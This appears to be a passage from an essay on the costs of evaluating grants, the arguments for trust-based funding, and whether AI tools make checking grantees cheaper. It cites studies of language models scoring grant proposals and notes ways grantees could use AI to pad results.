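The work in the table would cost about $10,300 per grant whatever the grant's size, which is 2% of a $500,000 grant but 21% of a $50,000 one. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grant Processes* measures the amount awarded per hour of paperwork, which shows the difference from the grantee's side. A typical grant investigation takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. This scheme would add 21 hours for the average grantee, for a total of 41, so the larger grant would bring in about $12,000 an hour and the smaller one about $1,200.

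For twenty small grants, the funder could ask for one prediction in the application and later email each grantee to ask how it turned out. This might take each grantee half a day and the funder a quarter of a day per grant. An outsider could also spend a day checking each of two randomly chosen grants, which would take half a day from each of those two grantees. The total cost is about $31,000, or 3.1% of the grant money. It falls to 1.8% if a grantee's day costs $800, which is more realistic for small groups.

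These checks would deter little, because grantees would face only a 10% chance of an audit and stand to lose only a $50,000 renewal. The funder could instead rule out renewals. The farm animal team at Coefficient Giving makes a few "experimental" grants of up to $300,000 that grantees cannot renew. It asks for no budget and holds a single check-in. Grantees have less reason to impress a funder that won't renew their grant, though they may still want a good record to show the next one.

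### The shortage of grantmakers

The funder's 40 days are worth more than the salaries paid for them. Those days are 18% of one grantmaker's working year, enough time to direct about $1.8 million in grants. Coefficient Giving says its biggest constraint is people, not funding, and someone who left its AI policy team in 2026 recalls that plausible proposals were turned down or left waiting because nobody had time to assess them. If a year's delay costs a tenth of a grant's value, the 40 days cost about $182,000, three times the salary figure, which would bring the scheme's total to 4.7% of the portfolio.

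If the whole field gave $1 billion a year in grants of this size, the scheme would take about 18 full-time staff on the funders' side. Many real grants are larger, so the scheme would need fewer staff, but probably still more than foundations usually employ for evaluation. *Benchmarking Foundation Evaluation Practices 2020* (Beer, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 161 foundations and found a median of one evaluation employee and 15.75 programme staff. Perhaps 30 to 60 people now make AI safety grants, so at that ratio AI safety funders would have two to four evaluators between them.

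Grantmakers need to help agree on the predictions, because they know which results would matter, but somebody with no background in AI could score the results, run the lottery and apply the renewal rule. That would cut the time grantmakers spend on the scheme from 40 days to 24.

### The case for relying on trust

Some funders would skip most of this. By default, Coefficient Giving asks for no formal written reports and usually checks in with a call or a form every six months. For some grants, especially small ones, it doesn't check in at all.

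In *Why Do We Bother?*, Bolduc (2021) goes further and suggests that foundations throw out reporting in its current form. In a long-running survey of grantees, the question about whether reporting helped them got the lowest ratings of more than forty questions. Only about 60% of grantees had discussed their report with anyone at the funder. Programme officers told Bolduc that they often knew what a report contained before reading it, or received it when they were already discussing the next grant. He advises funders not to ask for a report if they won't discuss it.

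Funders in the trust-based philanthropy movement, who try to give with fewer conditions, make a similar case. According to Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, the bi3 Fund in Cincinnati has dropped performance metrics and instead agrees with its grantees on what they all want to learn. Exponent Philanthropy's *Why Your Net Grant Matters* argues that familiarity with grantees can replace many requirements, and that funders should consider how much of a grant is left after the grantee has paid for the process.

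The surveys behind these arguments measure grantees' opinions and the hours they spend on reporting. They are good evidence that reporting often wastes time, but they can't show whether grantees do better work, or inflate their results less, when a funder trusts them.

Hits-based giving, or backing many long shots in the hope that a few succeed enormously, offers another reason to do less. If one of the twenty grants produces nearly all the value, catching some padding among the other nineteen saves little. If a grantmaker who spent those 40 days looking for new projects had a one in twenty chance of finding another such success, the search would be worth 5% of the whole portfolio, more than the scheme costs. This argument is weaker for lobbying than for research, because a bad lobbying campaign can do harm as well as waste money.

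In a small field, a grantmaker may also simply know who does good work. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen of Manifund, Oliver Habryka said he doubts that grantmaking works well as a full-time profession, because grantmakers lose touch with the work. He wants recommenders who are active in the field. Chen likes regranting because regrantors spend most of their time on their own projects. Both have a stake in this view, because Manifund runs a regranting programme and Habryka was planning a funding platform built around such recommenders.

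Habryka also thinks Longview's need for grants that look credible to outsiders often rules out 99% of the possible impact. That figure is a guess, and he was planning to compete with Longview for donors. Four agreed predictions could still have a similar effect, because a researcher with a strange idea may be unable to say what would count as success in twelve months and might choose a duller project that fits the form.

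Chen suggested charging for the work as another substitute for evaluation. Ticket sales show a conference's organisers whether people value it, and a training programme could charge employers for each person it places. Habryka replied that a careers adviser paid this way would have a conflict of interest, and Chen agreed that the adviser could end up sending everyone to the AI companies, which pay the most. Placement fees would then be another proxy that grantees could game.

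### Who gets trusted

Relying on trust favours people the funder already knows. The head of the Global Fund for Children told Malmgren that flexible funding is easier than the alternative if funder and grantee trust each other and have a good track record together. A new group has no such record, and there are so few grantmakers that most applicants will never spend much time with one.

Suppose a grantmaker knows 20 of 100 applicants, and a quarter of the acquaintances and a quarter of the strangers are excellent. The grantmaker recognises four of the five excellent acquaintances but only four of the 20 excellent strangers. The other 16 get no grants, so a review of past grants would not show that they were missed.

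Conflict-of-interest rules catch only part of this. Coefficient Giving makes its grant investigators update a list of disclosures at least once a year, and its lawyers can recommend an independent reviewer or ask an investigator to step aside. But a grantmaker who finds it easier to believe people with a familiar background may have nothing to disclose.

Habryka told Chen that rich people who can't judge the work usually give control of their money to someone they already know well. He does not defend this reliance on personal trust, and called it an intense bottleneck. He admires how GiveWell won over strangers by publishing its reasoning, and he wants donors to see which grants their money would fund before they commit it.

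Agreed predictions could do something similar for a new grantee. After a year, a group with no friends among the funders could show any of them what it had predicted and what had happened. The group would still need a first grant, and the paperwork would be a greater burden for two people than for Larkfield's eight. A small first grant with a single prediction would keep that burden low. A grantmaker who has followed Larkfield for years may already know about the committee lawyers and learn little from its report. But if the funder exempts the grantees it trusts from audits, it will have no way to find out when that trust is misplaced.

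### Whether AI makes checking cheaper

AI can already help assess applications, though the published tests used fairly weak models. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six models score 2,267 British research proposals. The best model's scores correlated at 0.19 with individual reviewers' scores, which correlated at only 0.24 with one another. It did much worse against final panel members, with a correlation of 0.14 compared with 0.38 between two panel members. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using such scores to spot the weakest proposals or to replace one of several reviewers. The models were small enough to run offline and saw only part of each application, so the best current models would probably do better.

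Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, planted flaws in six real proposals to test whether a small model would notice them. The model did best when it reviewed a proposal section by section. A panel of five AI personas cost more and did no better than a single reading. All the systems mostly missed unclear writing, and their comments tended to focus on compliance.

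That leaning is less of a problem in an audit, where much of the work is checking whether Larkfield's draft matches the bill or whether a research group's code produces the result the group reported. Suppose AI cuts each audit from eight auditor days to four by doing most of the work on documents and code. The scheme would save only $16,000, because most of its cost is the time that the funder and grantees spend. The funder would do better to keep paying for 32 auditor days and audit eight grantees instead of four. The chance of exposing a hidden failure would rise from 10% to 20%, and the renewal rate needed to make confession worthwhile would fall from 72% to 64%. The extra audits would cost about $30,000 in staff time.

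AI also makes it easier to write a proposal that looks good. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined proposals from two large American universities. At the National Institutes of Health, proposals that showed more use of AI were more likely to win funding, even when compared with others from the same researcher. The National Science Foundation's decisions showed no such link. AI may have helped some researchers explain good ideas more clearly, so the result isn't evidence of gaming, but a group can also use AI to make a poor idea look better.

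An applicant can also run a draft through an AI reviewer repeatedly, revising it until the score stops rising. Adding more AI reviewers may not help much. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), which used old Swedish medical proposals, the models agreed with one another more than with the human reviewers. They may therefore share mistakes, and a proposal revised to score well with one model could score well with the others.

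AI also makes padding easier after the grant. In the earlier model of composite scores, halving the effort padding takes doubles the amount of padding. Larkfield could split its research into eighteen papers instead of nine with little extra work. A surprise request for last month's meeting notes would also be a weaker check, since AI can write a plausible set in minutes. Auditors will have to rely less on documents the grantee could have produced for the audit, and more on the published bill, results they reproduce themselves and calls to the officials in Larkfield's diary.
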